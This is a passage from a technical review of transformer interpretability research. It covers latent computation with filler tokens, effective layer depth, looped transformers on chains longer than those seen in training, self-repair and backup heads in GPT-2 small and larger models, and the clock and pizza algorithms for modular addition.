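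The gain was smaller when a model had to recall two facts and add them, as in "What is the atomic number of tungsten plus the atomic number of carbon?" DeepSeek V3 went from 21 to 24 percent. Brauer and colleagues used the logit lens to read the first number (74, for tungsten) in the early dots, the second number (6) in later dots, and the sum in the last layers just before the answer. When the model got a question wrong, both numbers were usually still readable but the sum was missing, so the model had done the two lookups, which can run in parallel, but failed at the addition that depends on them.

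They then ran the model on two questions that differed only in the fact to recall, and copied what later positions read from the dots in the first run into the second. With 100 dots, the first question's answer rose from about 96th to 11th among the model's predictions in the second run, and the model gave that answer 13 percent of the time. The dots evidently carry some of the model's working, though the model doesn't rely on them alone.

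In the equations task, the intermediate values on the filler dots appeared in the same order across layers as in a run without filler, with early values in lower layers and the answer in higher ones. The computation was spread over more positions but still passed through the layers only once. When the model wrote out its steps, each value appeared just before the position where the model wrote it. These activations from a large model match what the theory of filler predicts.

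Filler doesn't always help. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) found that every kind of filler helped Qwen3-235B count variables, but none helped on an arithmetic task where the model scored near zero. On multiplication, the Fibonacci numbers raised accuracy by 1.5 percent, while names of animals or fruits cut it from about 90 percent to almost nothing. Computing capacity can't explain that collapse, and the paper attributes some of these effects to the filler changing how the model behaves. *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time* (2025) tested models with 1.7 to 32 billion weights and found that the best kind and number of filler tokens varied by model.

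Adding 500 counting tokens raised Astra's accuracy on competition maths from 77 to 89 percent, which removed about half of its errors. On Hash, one of the benchmarks the team thinks need serial reasoning, 1,000 tokens added fewer than 5 points to a score of 20 percent, which removed about 6 percent of its errors. The extra parallel computation these tokens allow seems to help much less on the serial task, although two benchmarks aren't enough to establish this.

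### Knowledge, layers or better use of layers

A longer horizon could mean only that a model has stored more patterns and recognises more questions on sight. The model should then improve most on questions that resemble its training text and struggle with combinations that nobody has written down. Some of the trend surely comes from knowledge, since Ward and colleagues' benchmarks include factual recall. Rohan Subramani (2026) at first suspected that OpenAI had trained Astra on the test problems, so he wrote new ones. He asked Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, 24 questions at least 20 times each and checked that neither produced any reasoning tokens.

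One set of questions asks for the element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in an inventor's surname. The inventor is the one who gave his name to the airport of a certain capital city, and the versions differ in how the question identifies that city. The longest version asks for the last national capital downstream on the longest river through Einstein's birthplace. Counting each lookup as a step, the results were:

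| Question starts from | Steps | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Einstein's birthplace | 6 | 20% | 0% |
| Ulm | 5 | 62% | 4% |
| The Danube | 4 | 70% | 0% |
| Belgrade | 3 | 100% | 30% |

A lack of knowledge can't easily explain the drop from 62 to 20 percent, because Einstein's birth in Ulm is a famous fact and everything after it is the same in both versions. The extra step seems to cause the drop, which suggests that Astra follows the chain but runs out of some resource before the end. The exact figures don't mean much, since this is one family of questions and 20 percent is four right answers out of 20. Subramani thinks a person who knew the facts could answer the questions Astra often misses in less than two minutes, far below Astra's supposed horizon of 15 to 40 minutes.

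If the extra capacity comes from more layers, the gains should be largest on long chains, and deeper models should have longer horizons. Ward and colleagues did find this among open models. A co-author writes in *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* that a model needs 1.3 times as many layers to double its horizon. Taken at face value, twice the layers would give about six times the horizon. But deeper models are usually bigger in every way. Sheffield and colleagues found that the number of layers grows roughly as the fourth root of the number of weights, so 1.3 times the layers goes with almost three times the weights. The co-author also warns that the 1.3 figure has several confounders.

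Depth also grows too slowly to explain the whole trend. Sheffield and colleagues expect it to double in three to four years. Over that time, the horizon would grow about eight- to fifteenfold at Ward and colleagues' rate.

The remaining possibility is that newer models use their layers better, for example because they can apply a fact at more points in a chain. If so, they should improve on new combinations of known facts even at the same depth. The equations task shows room for this improvement, because DeepSeek V3 correctly answered many of the questions it had missed once it was given filler. Filler adds no layers, so the model had been failing on chains that fit within its depth.

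Another failure seems to have a similar cause. A commenter on Ward and colleagues' post reported that GPT-5.5 can't reliably count down from a number below 100 while replacing every multiple of seven with other text. There are only 14 such multiples, so the task needs no rare knowledge and little depth. But after writing 85, the model has to work out that 84 comes next and test it before it appears in the text. The model may have learned to recognise multiples of seven mainly among numbers it reads. If so, this is the same obstacle as a fact stored only in the lower layers, which the model can't reach halfway through a chain. The commenter gave no error rates, and this explanation is a guess.

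Subramani suspects that Astra overcomes this obstacle by looping its layers, which would give it several chances to look up a fact stored in the early layers. OpenAI hasn't confirmed press reports that Astra is a looped transformer. Sebastian Raschka (2026), who writes about the design of language models, thinks it very likely is one, but attributes most of its performance to better training methods and data.

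## Whether layers add new steps, and what changes when layers are repeated

Ward and colleagues found that deeper open models can handle longer tasks without writing out steps. The extra layers might run new steps that build on earlier results, or they might only do the same work more precisely. Which is true depends on the model's effective depth, which counts the layers whose output later layers build on and excludes those that only adjust the final prediction.

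### What the upper layers do

Csordás and colleagues studied this mainly in Llama 3.1 70B, a Meta model with 80 layers. They skipped one layer at a time and measured how much this changed what each later layer adds to the stream:

change in layer l = ‖cₗ − cₗ′‖ / ‖cₗ‖

Here cₗ is what layer l normally adds, and cₗ′ is what it adds when the earlier layer is skipped. Skipping a layer in the second half of the model changed what later layers added much less than skipping one in the first half, where the change was large, but it affected the model's predictions about as much. The upper layers therefore do important work, but mostly without using each other's results.

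The researchers then skipped a layer only for the first part of a text and measured the effect on later tokens. Skipping a layer in the second half of the model had almost no effect, except for a few layers at the very top. Under the logit lens, predictions also started to approach the final ones around the middle of the model. Csordás and colleagues conclude that the second half mostly refines the prediction for the current token.

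This fits earlier studies that Csordás and colleagues review, in which removing a layer or swapping two neighbouring layers did little damage, except near the top and bottom of the stack. In one study, removing half the layers barely lowered scores on a general-knowledge test. If every layer needed the result of the one before, swapping two should do far more damage. Maths scores fell more in these studies, so Csordás and colleagues used mostly maths problems.

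### Harder problems, same layers

To test whether the later steps of a calculation happen in higher layers, Csordás and colleagues replaced a token's activations at one layer with an average over many examples. If this changes the answer, the model was still using that token's information at that layer. In Llama 3.1 8B, every token of an arithmetic problem mattered until about the middle of the model, and none mattered much after that. The numbers needed for later steps did not stay important longer than the others. A question that chained two facts gave a less clear result, but the second half of the model again seemed to do little.

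They also calculated a depth score, which is the average layer number weighted by each layer's importance:

depth score = Σₗ l × eₗ / Σₗ eₗ

The importance eₗ is the effect of skipping layer l on later tokens. The score is the average layer number, weighted by importance. If layers 10, 20 and 30 have importance 3, 2 and 1, the score is 16.7, and if they have importance 1, 2 and 3, it is 23.3. The score did not rise with the difficulty of competition maths problems or with the number of steps in chained questions.

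In the third test, Csordás and colleagues trained linear maps from every layer of Qwen 2.5 1.5B, which has 28 layers, to every layer of Qwen 2.5 14B, which has 48. Layers at the same relative depth matched best, so layer 14 of the small model would correspond roughly to layer 24 of the large one. This suggests that the larger model does similar work in smaller steps. If it did something new in its extra layers, the small model's activations should predict those layers badly.

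These tests are based on little data. Many of the plots use 10 problems from GSM8K, a set of school maths questions, and the depth score uses 20 examples per level. The researchers took the largest effect across examples so that a layer used only occasionally would still count, but 10 problems may not include one that needs a long computation. The linear maps come from a single pair of models, and they could have a low overall error yet miss a small new feature that matters only for hard questions. Qwen 3 32B was also an exception, because it used all its layers. Its lower layers gathered information largely independently, and later layers began to combine it from about layer 40.

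Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, extended the tests to more of the Qwen 2.5 family. They estimated effective depth in three ways:

- the layer where contributions switch from mostly cancelling what is in the stream to mostly reinforcing it
- the layer where the logit lens's distance from the final prediction falls below half its maximum
- the layer where more than 30 percent of the logit lens's top five tokens match the final top five

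The table shows their results on GSM8K for models without long-reasoning training, with the share of all layers in brackets.

| Model | Layers | Switch to reinforcing | Half the distance | Top tokens match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 28 | 16 (61%) | 22 (82%) | 23 (86%) |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 28 | 11 (43%) | 23 (86%) | 24 (89%) |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 48 | 30 (65%) | 40 (85%) | 45 (96%) |
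| Qwen2.5-32B | 64 | 46 (73%) | 57 (91%) | 59 (94%) |

Hu and colleagues conclude that the effective share of layers stays stable as models grow. This roughly holds for the last two measures, but the first ranges from 43 to 73 percent, and the three differ by up to 15 layers on the same model. One measure gave a small reasoning model an effective depth of 1, and Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their measures are somewhat unstable. The logit lens measures also track the depth at which the prediction settles, and layers may stop building on one another at a different depth.

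The results on difficulty and reasoning training don't depend on such precise values. On the first measure, the 32B model had an effective depth of 43 layers when completing everyday sentences and 46 on both school and contest maths. A version trained to write long chains of thought also had 46 on contest maths. Reasoning training seems to have improved what the model does across many forward passes, not how many layers it uses in each one.

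### Many layers making the same correction

Csordás and colleagues find that depth predicts performance across 132 open models, even after accounting for width. If extra layers don't add steps, it is not obvious why they help. *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues, 2026) proposes that most layers act like an ensemble, each making a noisy estimate of the same correction, so that averaging cancels some of the noise.

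The argument gives a prediction. If each of L layers makes an independent error of typical size σ, the average has an error of about σ/√L. Near the best possible prediction, the loss (the training measure of error) grows with the square of this deviation, so

part of the loss that depends on depth ∝ (σ/√L)² = σ²/L

Doubling the number of layers should then halve this part of the loss. If layers instead took small steps along a smooth path, the theory predicts that a fully trained model's loss would typically fall as 1/L³, so doubling the layers would cut it to an eighth. Liu and colleagues fitted about 200 data points from Chinchilla, a family of different-sized language models, and found an exponent of 1.2 ± 0.3, much closer to 1 than to 3.

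Measurements of activations support the same conclusion. In a Pythia model with 410 million weights, the middle layers rotated the residual stream by similar small angles for 99.6 percent of tokens. Most of the remaining tokens seemed to be the first in their documents. In deeper Pythia models each rotation was smaller, roughly in inverse proportion to the number of layers. Successive updates pointed in nearly unrelated directions, so the stream does not seem to follow a smooth path.

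This evidence is about averages over ordinary text. If one token in a thousand needed a long serial computation, those tokens would hardly affect the average loss. Liu and colleagues also say they can't rule out another mechanism that produces the same pattern.

### How a model can be both redundant and serial

Averaging and serial computation can happen in the same network. Liu and colleagues suggest that layers may form groups that do different jobs, with the layers in each group doing similar work. In their example, Pythia-12B completes "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle" by using one group of layers to retrieve information about the Space Needle and a later group to produce the city from that information. A model with 40 layers might run four dependent steps with about ten layers on each. Removing one layer would then do little damage even though the steps are serial.

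Much of the serial work researchers have found also happens in the lower or middle layers. When Llama 3 8B got a two-step question right, Biran and colleagues could on average read the answers to both steps in the lower half of the model. Feucht and colleagues traced much of Llama-3.1-8B's addition to layer 18 of 32. Higher layers contain many neurons that raise the scores of particular answers, as one would expect if the upper half mostly refines the prediction.

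Averages can also hide the use of more layers. Curth and colleagues tested models on questions about family relationships. When a chain was longer, models trained on the task began combining information at an earlier layer and finished at a later one. A depth score could fail to show this, because the average layer is 20 whether a model uses layers 15 to 25 evenly for a short chain or layers 10 to 30 evenly for a long one. Averaging over all the tokens in an answer, as Hu and colleagues did, can also hide the difference.

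Training a model directly on a task sometimes changes how it uses its layers. Csordás and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 3B further on arithmetic, and this barely affected anything except the last one or two tokens before the answer. Curth and colleagues found that training all the weights of GPT-2 and Pythia models did change how those models used their layers. The two experiments used different models, tasks and measures, so it is hard to say which difference explains the results.

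However, using more layers for harder problems did not make the models generalize better. After training on chains of up to ten relationships, the fully retrained models did worse on chains of 11 to 15. Models trained with only small changes to their attention weights kept their accuracy, even though their answers appeared at similar depths for short and long chains. Curth and colleagues suggest that the fully retrained models had no spare layers left. The longer stories may also contain shortcuts, since they include more siblings, who often don't change the answer. In either case, a model can spread its work over more layers without learning a procedure that works at any length.

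### What looped models do with each pass

A looped transformer needs to learn a repeated step only once, so comparing it with an ordinary transformer can test whether having to relearn steps keeps ordinary models shallow. The comparison is limited by scale, because the looped language models that research groups have released have between 1 and 3.5 billion weights (*Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models*, 2026).

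Saunshi and colleagues trained looped and ordinary models on 250 billion tokens of text in 2025. Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026) report in *Loop, Think, & Generalize* that, at the same total depth, the looped models were better suited to reasoning but worse at memorising and at predicting text. Depth can't explain the difference, since it was equal. The looped models had fewer separate weights, which would explain their weaker memory and might push training towards reusable rules.

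In a smaller comparison, Csordás and colleagues trained two 244-million-weight models from scratch on maths problems. One was a standard transformer and the other was MoEUT, a transformer that shares its layers and sends each token through a few of many expert subnetworks. Judging by a few examples, MoEUT used more of its depth and varied it more from problem to problem. On multiplication and division problems longer than those in training, MoEUT scored 63 percent and the standard transformer 48 when they had learned to predict only the answers, but MoEUT scored 36 percent and the standard transformer 41 when they had also learned to predict the questions.

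When a model repeats its layers, each pass may go through the same stages again rather than do the next part of one long computation. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) studied four looped language models. In most of them, each pass went through the same stages as a whole ordinary model, from mixing information between tokens to refining the prediction. In three of the four, the stream soon settled into a fixed cycle, so later passes changed almost nothing. In the fourth, Ouro, which has 1.4 billion weights, the stream kept drifting.

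Once the answer is ready, it helps if the model's activations settle, because extra passes then leave the answer unchanged. But the model can't run new serial steps while its activations stay the same from one pass to the next. *LSTM-UT and Bounded Gated Memory for Looped Transformers* (2026) makes this point about cellular automata, where a fixed point is the wrong target because the cells in a grid have to keep changing according to a rule.

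### Longer chains than in training

The clearest evidence of extra serial steps comes from a small looped model that was given more passes with the same weights. Kohli and colleagues invented 200 entities with 10 relations between them and trained four-layer transformers to follow chains of relations. The models began with single facts and two-step chains and moved on to longer chains only after reaching 95 percent accuracy.

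Models trained with six passes learned chains of up to 13 steps, and those trained with eight passes learned up to 16, or about two steps per pass. With a tree of merges, the chain length would have grown much faster with each pass, so the models seem to have followed the chain a fixed number of steps at a time. They took more than 1.3 million training updates to learn chains of up to four steps, but then fewer than 8,000 for each additional step until they reached 22. A composed table would need new entries for every length, so this looks much more like one rule that the models reuse.

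Kohli and colleagues then trained several models only on chains of up to 12 steps. The models did poorly on longer chains when run with the same number of passes as in training. With more passes, the model trained with six could follow chains of 14 steps, and the model trained with eight could follow chains of 19. Extra passes add serial computation but no stored knowledge, so the amount of serial computation must have been limiting the models on these chains.

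Results from other tasks are mixed. *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping* (2026) tested addition of binary numbers longer than those in training. Ordinary transformers, including one with 60 layers, failed on numbers slightly longer than those in training. Some looped models stayed accurate on much longer numbers, but accuracy collapsed in others with the same design. The standard deviation of accuracy across training runs was about 0.1 for looped models and below 0.01 for ordinary ones. These figures use the best number of passes for each model, which nobody would know in advance.

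In *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer*, Chen (2026) found that a looped transformer could tell which points in a network are connected at greater distances than in training. Ordinary transformers could barely do this at those distances. On nested logic and text about relationships, the looped model came within two points of, but did not beat, ordinary models with at least four times as many weights.

A model with longer reach is not always working one step at a time. *Learning to Extrapolate in Depth with Looped Transformers* (2026) analyses networks in which the distance over which a model can detect connections triples with every pass, reaching 81 links after four passes, so such a model is running a fast parallel algorithm. With weight sharing, both this algorithm and the two-steps-per-pass method need little storage.

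### When more passes stop helping

A looped model's answers eventually get worse with more passes, a problem researchers call overthinking. Kohli and colleagues measured the gap between the right answer's score and that of the highest-scoring wrong answer. The gap grew with each pass, peaked and then shrank, and the peak was lower for longer chains. The gap shrank more slowly in models trained with a varying number of passes. Feeding the original question back in at every pass, which had helped in earlier work on other tasks, did not solve the problem.

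It is also hard to decide when a model should stop repeating its layers. A model can stop when its prediction barely changes between passes, but Kohli and colleagues found that this often ended the computation too early, because the prediction could stay almost the same while the model was still uncertain. Their models did better when the rule also required a confident prediction, and the number of passes then matched the length of the chain more closely.

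Gains in language models are smaller. *UpLoop* (2026) added loops to an existing language model and trained it with up to three passes. A fourth pass raised its average benchmark score from 58.07 to 58.55, close to the 58.70 of a model trained with four. The gain varied across tasks. Geiping and colleagues reported in 2025 that their looped language model Huginn improved with more passes, but Blayney and colleagues later found that it settles quickly, and its gains presumably stop once it does. Ouro did not settle, but Blayney and colleagues have preliminary evidence that unstable models fail when they run for more passes than they had in training.

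### Depth, data or the optimiser

The results from looped models show that fixed depth limits small models on chains longer than those in training. They don't explain why large models use so few of their dozens of layers for steps that depend on earlier ones. The training text, the optimiser and the design of the residual stream could all contribute.

The pattern doesn't require text, because protein models show it too. Siji, Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Words to Amino Acids*, applied similar tests to seven families of protein models. Skipping many of the later layers again had little effect on the rest of the computation, whether the models predicted the next amino acid, filled in hidden ones or were trained by gradually removing noise. In the ESM3 family, however, the layers with the weakest effects were mainly the earliest.

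Upper layers have more difficulty changing the direction of the residual stream, because every layer adds to the stream and its vector tends to get longer. If a layer adds a vector of length 10 at right angles to a stream of length 20, it turns the stream by about 27 degrees. If the stream has grown to length 100, the same addition turns it by only about 6 degrees. An upper layer could compensate by producing larger outputs, but that usually takes larger weights, which weight decay penalises. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) argues that the growing stream and weight decay together push models towards weak upper layers. The cause would then lie partly in the optimiser and partly in the architecture.

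Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *DepthBench*, tested the architecture more directly by training models with about 400 million weights on the same data, some shallow and wide and others deep and narrow. In the standard design, the loss on new text rose from 2.759 with 16 layers to 2.782 with 32, so trading width for depth made the models slightly worse. In a design that lets each layer draw directly on the outputs of all earlier layers, the loss fell from 2.751 to 2.718. A design with several residual streams also improved with depth, and both of these designs kept improving up to 70 layers.

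These differences are only about 1 percent, and a lower loss doesn't prove that a model runs more dependent steps. But Wang and colleagues also found that upper layers in the two newer designs did more distinct work, while those in the standard design became more alike. The standard models' residual connections therefore seem to have made it hard for them to use their depth. DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K3 use related designs, so findings about Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 may not fully apply to them.

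How many layers a model uses also depends on what it has to predict. In Csordás and colleagues' experiment with maths problems, both the standard transformer and MoEUT used more layers on the answers when they weren't trained to predict the questions. A question is mostly unpredictable, and ordinary text also contains many unpredictable tokens. The researchers suspect that modelling this uncertainty takes up capacity.

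An experiment would have to vary these causes one at a time to separate them. Researchers could train ordinary and looped models of the same total depth on the same text, with and without many multi-step examples, and repeat this with different weight decay and residual designs. Fixed depth would be the cause if only extra layers or passes helped with long chains. If changing the data or the optimiser helped at the same depth, whichever one helped would be the cause instead.

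The test should also separate knowledge from steps. Subramani's questions about Einstein's birthplace would suit a large looped model because their longer versions add steps while relying on mostly the same facts. If the number of passes needed for a right answer rose with each extra lookup, the model would be using its passes as serial steps. If extra passes helped short and long versions equally, those passes would more likely be refining an answer the model had already found.

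## Backup components and self-repair

Removing part of a language model often does less damage than expected, partly because layers do overlapping work. Some components also change their output when an earlier component is missing, which makes up for part of the loss. Researchers call this self-repair.

### How GPT-2 small picks a name

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) came across a clear case in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model predicts "Mary". They traced most of this behaviour to 26 of the 144 heads, which together find the names in the sentence, rule out any that appears twice, and output the one left. The table lists these heads, counting layers from 0.

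| Type of head | Number | Layers | What the heads do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate-token heads | 3 | 0 and 3 | Detect at the second "John" that the name has appeared before |
| Previous-token heads | 2 | 2 and 4 | Record at each position which token came before it |
| Induction heads | 4 | 5 and 6 | Use that record to detect the repeated name by another route |
| Inhibition heads | 4 | 7 and 8 | Steer later heads away from the repeated name |
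| Name movers | 3 | 9 and 10 | Copy the remaining name to the output |
| Negative name movers | 2 | 10 and 11 | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name movers | 8 | 9 to 11 | Copy names when the name movers are missing |

Many of these heads form a chain. The induction heads depend on the previous-token heads, the inhibition heads on the induction heads, and the name movers on the inhibition heads. The chain has four dependent steps in 12 layers, or three if it starts from the duplicate-token heads. This looks much more like a short algorithm than a vote among heuristics, and the model makes more errors where the algorithm should fail, in sentences that mention both names twice. In those sentences, it scored the wrong name higher 23 percent of the time, compared with 0.7 percent normally.

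Wang and colleagues measured performance by the margin between the two names' scores, which averaged 3.56. They then removed all three name movers, the heads that had been writing the answer, by replacing their outputs with averages from similar sentences about three unrelated people. The margin fell by only 5 percent. Other heads now copied the right name, and the negative name movers lowered its score less than before, with one raising it.

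The researchers gave the label "backup" to eight of the heads that took over. Four of these behave much like name movers, two copy both names about equally, and two attend mainly to the repeated name.

### Direct and total effects

A component's direct effect is what it adds to the answer's score by itself. Its total effect is how much the score falls when a researcher removes it and lets all later components react. Self-repair is the difference between the two.

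Suppose a head adds 2 points to the right answer's score and the rest of the model adds 3. In model A, a later component subtracts half of whatever the head adds. In model B, a later component adds 1 point only if the head is missing.

| | Head | Later component | Rest of the model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, intact | 2 | −1 | 3 | 4 |
| Model A, head removed | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Model B, intact | 2 | 0 | 3 | 5 |
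| Model B, head removed | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 |

In both models the head has a direct effect of 2 and a total effect of 1, so the self-repair is 1. Researchers can't tell from the final scores which mechanism is at work. They have to check what the later component does in the intact model, where it subtracts a point in model A and does nothing in model B.

### Repair in other models

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, looked for self-repair in Chinchilla 7B, a Google DeepMind model with 32 layers. They gave it 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about which sport Honus Wagner played, and replaced the output of one whole attention layer at a time with its output on other prompts. In one example, replacing the output of attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 add more to the score of the model's top answer, while the contributions of the other attention layers hardly changed.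 The researchers called this the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster whose heads grow back.

Some of the repair came from late MLPs, which normally lower the top answer's score and did so less after the ablation. For layers in the middle of the model, the two responses together restored about 70 percent of the lost score. When the researchers removed layer 23, almost all of the response came from the MLPs.

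Removing a whole layer is drastic, so Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed single heads. They also used up to a million tokens of ordinary text instead of one type of question. Many heads in the later layers of several models showed self-repair, but the amount varied greatly between tokens, even for the same head. Sometimes removing a helpful head raised the right answer's score. They concluded that self-repair probably has no single clear explanation.

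### Where the repair comes from

Some of the repair comes from reduced suppression. The two negative name movers in GPT-2 small lower the score of a name that earlier heads have promoted, so they have less to lower once the name movers are removed. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) attribute 39 percent of the self-repair in the name task to these two heads and find that the backup heads work in a qualitatively different way.

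Single neurons can also compensate for a removed head. Rushing and Nanda found neurons in the last MLP layer that partly cancel what an earlier head wrote, and cancel less when that head is missing. In Llama-7B, the most important of the layer's 11,008 neurons often restored at least a tenth of a removed head's direct effect. But in a small Pythia model, no neuron was among the ten most important for more than 16 percent of the tokens. Different neurons cancel different predictions, which fits the idea that the model uses many narrow rules.

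Wang and colleagues speculate that a model subtracts from its own answer because doing so makes it less confident, which limits the penalty in training when it is wrong.

Repair can also happen without any component reacting. Before a transformer computes its final scores, it divides the residual stream by a number proportional to the stream's length. If a head's output points the same way as the rest of the stream, removing it makes the stream shorter. The model then divides by a smaller number, which makes all the remaining scores larger:

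new score = (old length / new length) × (old score − head's direct effect)

Suppose the right answer scores 10, the head contributes 0.5, and the old length is 1.02 times the new one. The new score is 1.02 × 9.5, or 9.69, so it falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5. The 2 percent change in length makes up for almost 40 percent of the loss. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling restores roughly 30 percent of a head's direct effect on average. The clearest evidence is from Pythia models, where only the rescaling comes after the last layer's heads, yet removing those heads still lowers the score by less than their direct effect.

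Finally, a model may have other heads that can do the same job. Rushing and Nanda observed backup heads copying names in ordinary text even when the name movers were intact. When they gave the backups the residual stream that the name movers normally read, the backups started copying names in the name task too. *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* (2024) classified heads from their weights alone and found 31 previously unknown name-copying heads in GPT-2 medium.

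A duplicate head produces self-repair only if it contributes less while the first head is active. If two heads always add 2 points each, removing one lowers the total by 2 points. Rushing and Nanda suggest that the first head to perform a task also removes the signal that triggers it, so if that head is missing, the signal remains and activates a later head.

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, measured how much each mechanism contributes to self-repair in GPT-2 XL. When they removed the ten heads that contributed most to the right name, the rest of the model restored 0.97 points of the margin. Of this, 0.51 points came from other heads and MLPs adding more to the right name, 0.32 from weaker suppression, and 0.14 from rescaling.

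### Backups that are partly on all the time

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, tested whether backup components in GPT-2 small switch on when other components fail, as their name suggests. When they removed the three name movers, the backups' direct contribution to the margin rose from 0.57 to 1.68, and the margin fell only from 2.57 to 2.29. Holding the backups at their normal output, so that they could not respond, lowered the margin by another 0.57 points. The backups' contribution had risen by 1.11 points, so something else presumably made up for about half of that when they were frozen.

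The response depends on which heads are removed, not just on how much damage the removal does. When the researchers removed the name movers and ranked the remaining heads by how much their importance grew, the ranking separated the known backups from other heads with a score of 0.94, where 0.5 is chance. The score fell to about 0.40 when they instead removed other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage. Rescaling doesn't explain most of the growth, because the backups kept about 80 percent of it when the researchers held the rescaling fixed.

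Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that no switch exists. They asked four models of seven to nine billion weights whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried more than half of the verdict. Instead of deleting these neurons, the researchers turned their signal down in steps, from its normal value to the value for the opposite answer. A component that switches on should stay flat at first and then jump. They found that the contribution of most later components changed in a straight line:

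contribution = baseline + slope × strength of the main signal

Of 81 later components, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. Of these, 52 had a negative slope, so they supported the verdict more, or opposed it less, as the main signal weakened. Lines fitted at three signal strengths also predicted the responses at strengths in between fairly well. Rescaling explained at most 4.5 percent of the response. In GPT-2 small's name circuit, seven of the ten testable heads followed the same law, all with negative slopes.

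The straight lines don't completely rule out switches, because each point is an average over hundreds of pairs of statements. Switches that flip at different levels for different statements could also produce a line. The researchers also chose candidates whose outputs were related to truth or falsity, and they studied only one task in these four models.

Still, the two studies conflict less than their wording suggests. Gong and colleagues call the backups dormant, but those heads already added 0.57 points in the intact model and added more as the researchers removed more name movers. Such a head also has a negative slope. Most self-repair is therefore probably ordinary behaviour that ablation makes visible, and the models probably have no special procedure for missing parts.

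Self-repair also occurs when heads are damaged but not removed. When Gupta and colleagues reduced the weights of ten important heads in a small Pythia model to 4 bits each, the heads' direct contribution fell by 1.70 points, but the margin fell by only 0.54.

### Ensembles of short paths

Studies of image classifiers suggested an explanation for this robustness before transformers existed. Like a transformer, a residual network adds each layer's output to a running total, so information can go through a layer or around it. A network with 10 layers therefore contains 2¹⁰, or 1,024, paths from input to output. The average path goes through five layers, and only one goes through all ten. Deleting a layer removes half the paths.

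Veit and colleagues (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, removed layers from trained image classifiers. They found that the paths that mattered most were short and that layers often did not depend on one another. In *Multi-Residual Networks* (2016), a wide 14-layer network had an error rate of 6.42 percent on a standard set of small images, compared with 6.37 and 6.61 percent for two 110-layer networks with the same number of weights.

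Littwin and Wolf (2016) argued in *The Loss Surface of Residual Networks* that most of the paths that matter are shorter than half the network's depth at first, but get longer as training progresses.

We can also learn little about any one task from the ensemble view. GPT-2 small has many short paths, but its choice between "Mary" and "John" still depends on a chain of several heads.

### What the redundancy is evidence for

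If a model uses overlapping heuristics, its answers should be robust. When thirty rules raise the score of 158 and a researcher removes one, the other twenty-nine are usually enough to produce that answer. But if the rules don't use one another's outputs, the score should still fall by the full amount that the missing rule contributed, apart from the effect of rescaling. In self-repair, later components respond to what earlier ones wrote, so it is evidence against fully independent rules. It is not strong evidence for long serial computation, because a suppressor needs only one dependent step to check whether an answer is already in the stream.

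Wang and colleagues guessed that backup heads come from dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training so that it learns to work without them. Dropout could have made the effect stronger in GPT-2, but it can't be the whole explanation, because Chinchilla 7B also repairs itself and DeepMind trained it without dropout. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that gradient descent may sometimes break components during training, which would also favour networks that can cope with the loss.

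Rescaling explains a good part of the repair of single heads on ordinary text, but little of it in the name circuit or the true-or-false task.

The name circuit may be better described as one chain with several interchangeable parts at some of its steps than as an algorithm stored twice. There is some evidence for a second copy, since several backups can do the name movers' job and the model detects the repeated name by two routes. But half of the backups are poor copies, and a complete duplicate would have to replace every step. Rushing and Nanda's informal impression is that models don't repair the loss of previous-token and induction heads, which do the early steps.

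Researchers may also have missed part of the chain. If a model ran two identical circuits and needed only one, either circuit alone would reproduce its behaviour, so a search could stop after finding one. To check for this, Wang and colleagues removed the same heads from their circuit and the full model and compared the effects. The two responded alike for most choices of heads, but a search for the worst case found sets where their margins differed by up to 3.09 points, which is most of the original margin of 3.56. So the 26 heads, even with the backups included, don't fully account for how the model does the task.

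Gupta and colleagues compared six Pythia models on the name task and found that larger models repaired themselves less well, the opposite of what one might expect if larger models mainly added more overlapping rules. They removed enough name-copying heads from each model to take away 0.5 points of direct contribution. The smallest model, with 410 million weights, restored all of it and ended up slightly ahead, while the largest, with 12 billion, still lost 0.38 points. The smaller models tended to overshoot in the middle layers and then suppress the answer, so they had more suppression to release when heads were removed. In the two largest, the margin kept rising until the output.

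Larger models did not have more backup on this task. But the task tests only one skill, and the researchers chose heads that copy names, so larger models may have more redundancy elsewhere.

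## Simple functions with complicated internal mechanisms

The rule behind GPT-2 small's choice of "Mary" can be stated in one sentence, but the 26 attention heads that researchers found did not fully account for how the model applies it. Explaining how a network applies a short rule can take a long description, even when the network is small enough for researchers to examine every weight.

### Clocks and pizzas

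Modular addition is a simple function that Nanda and colleagues' network computed with the clock algorithm. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained similar networks with a modulus of 59 and found that some used the "pizza" method instead.

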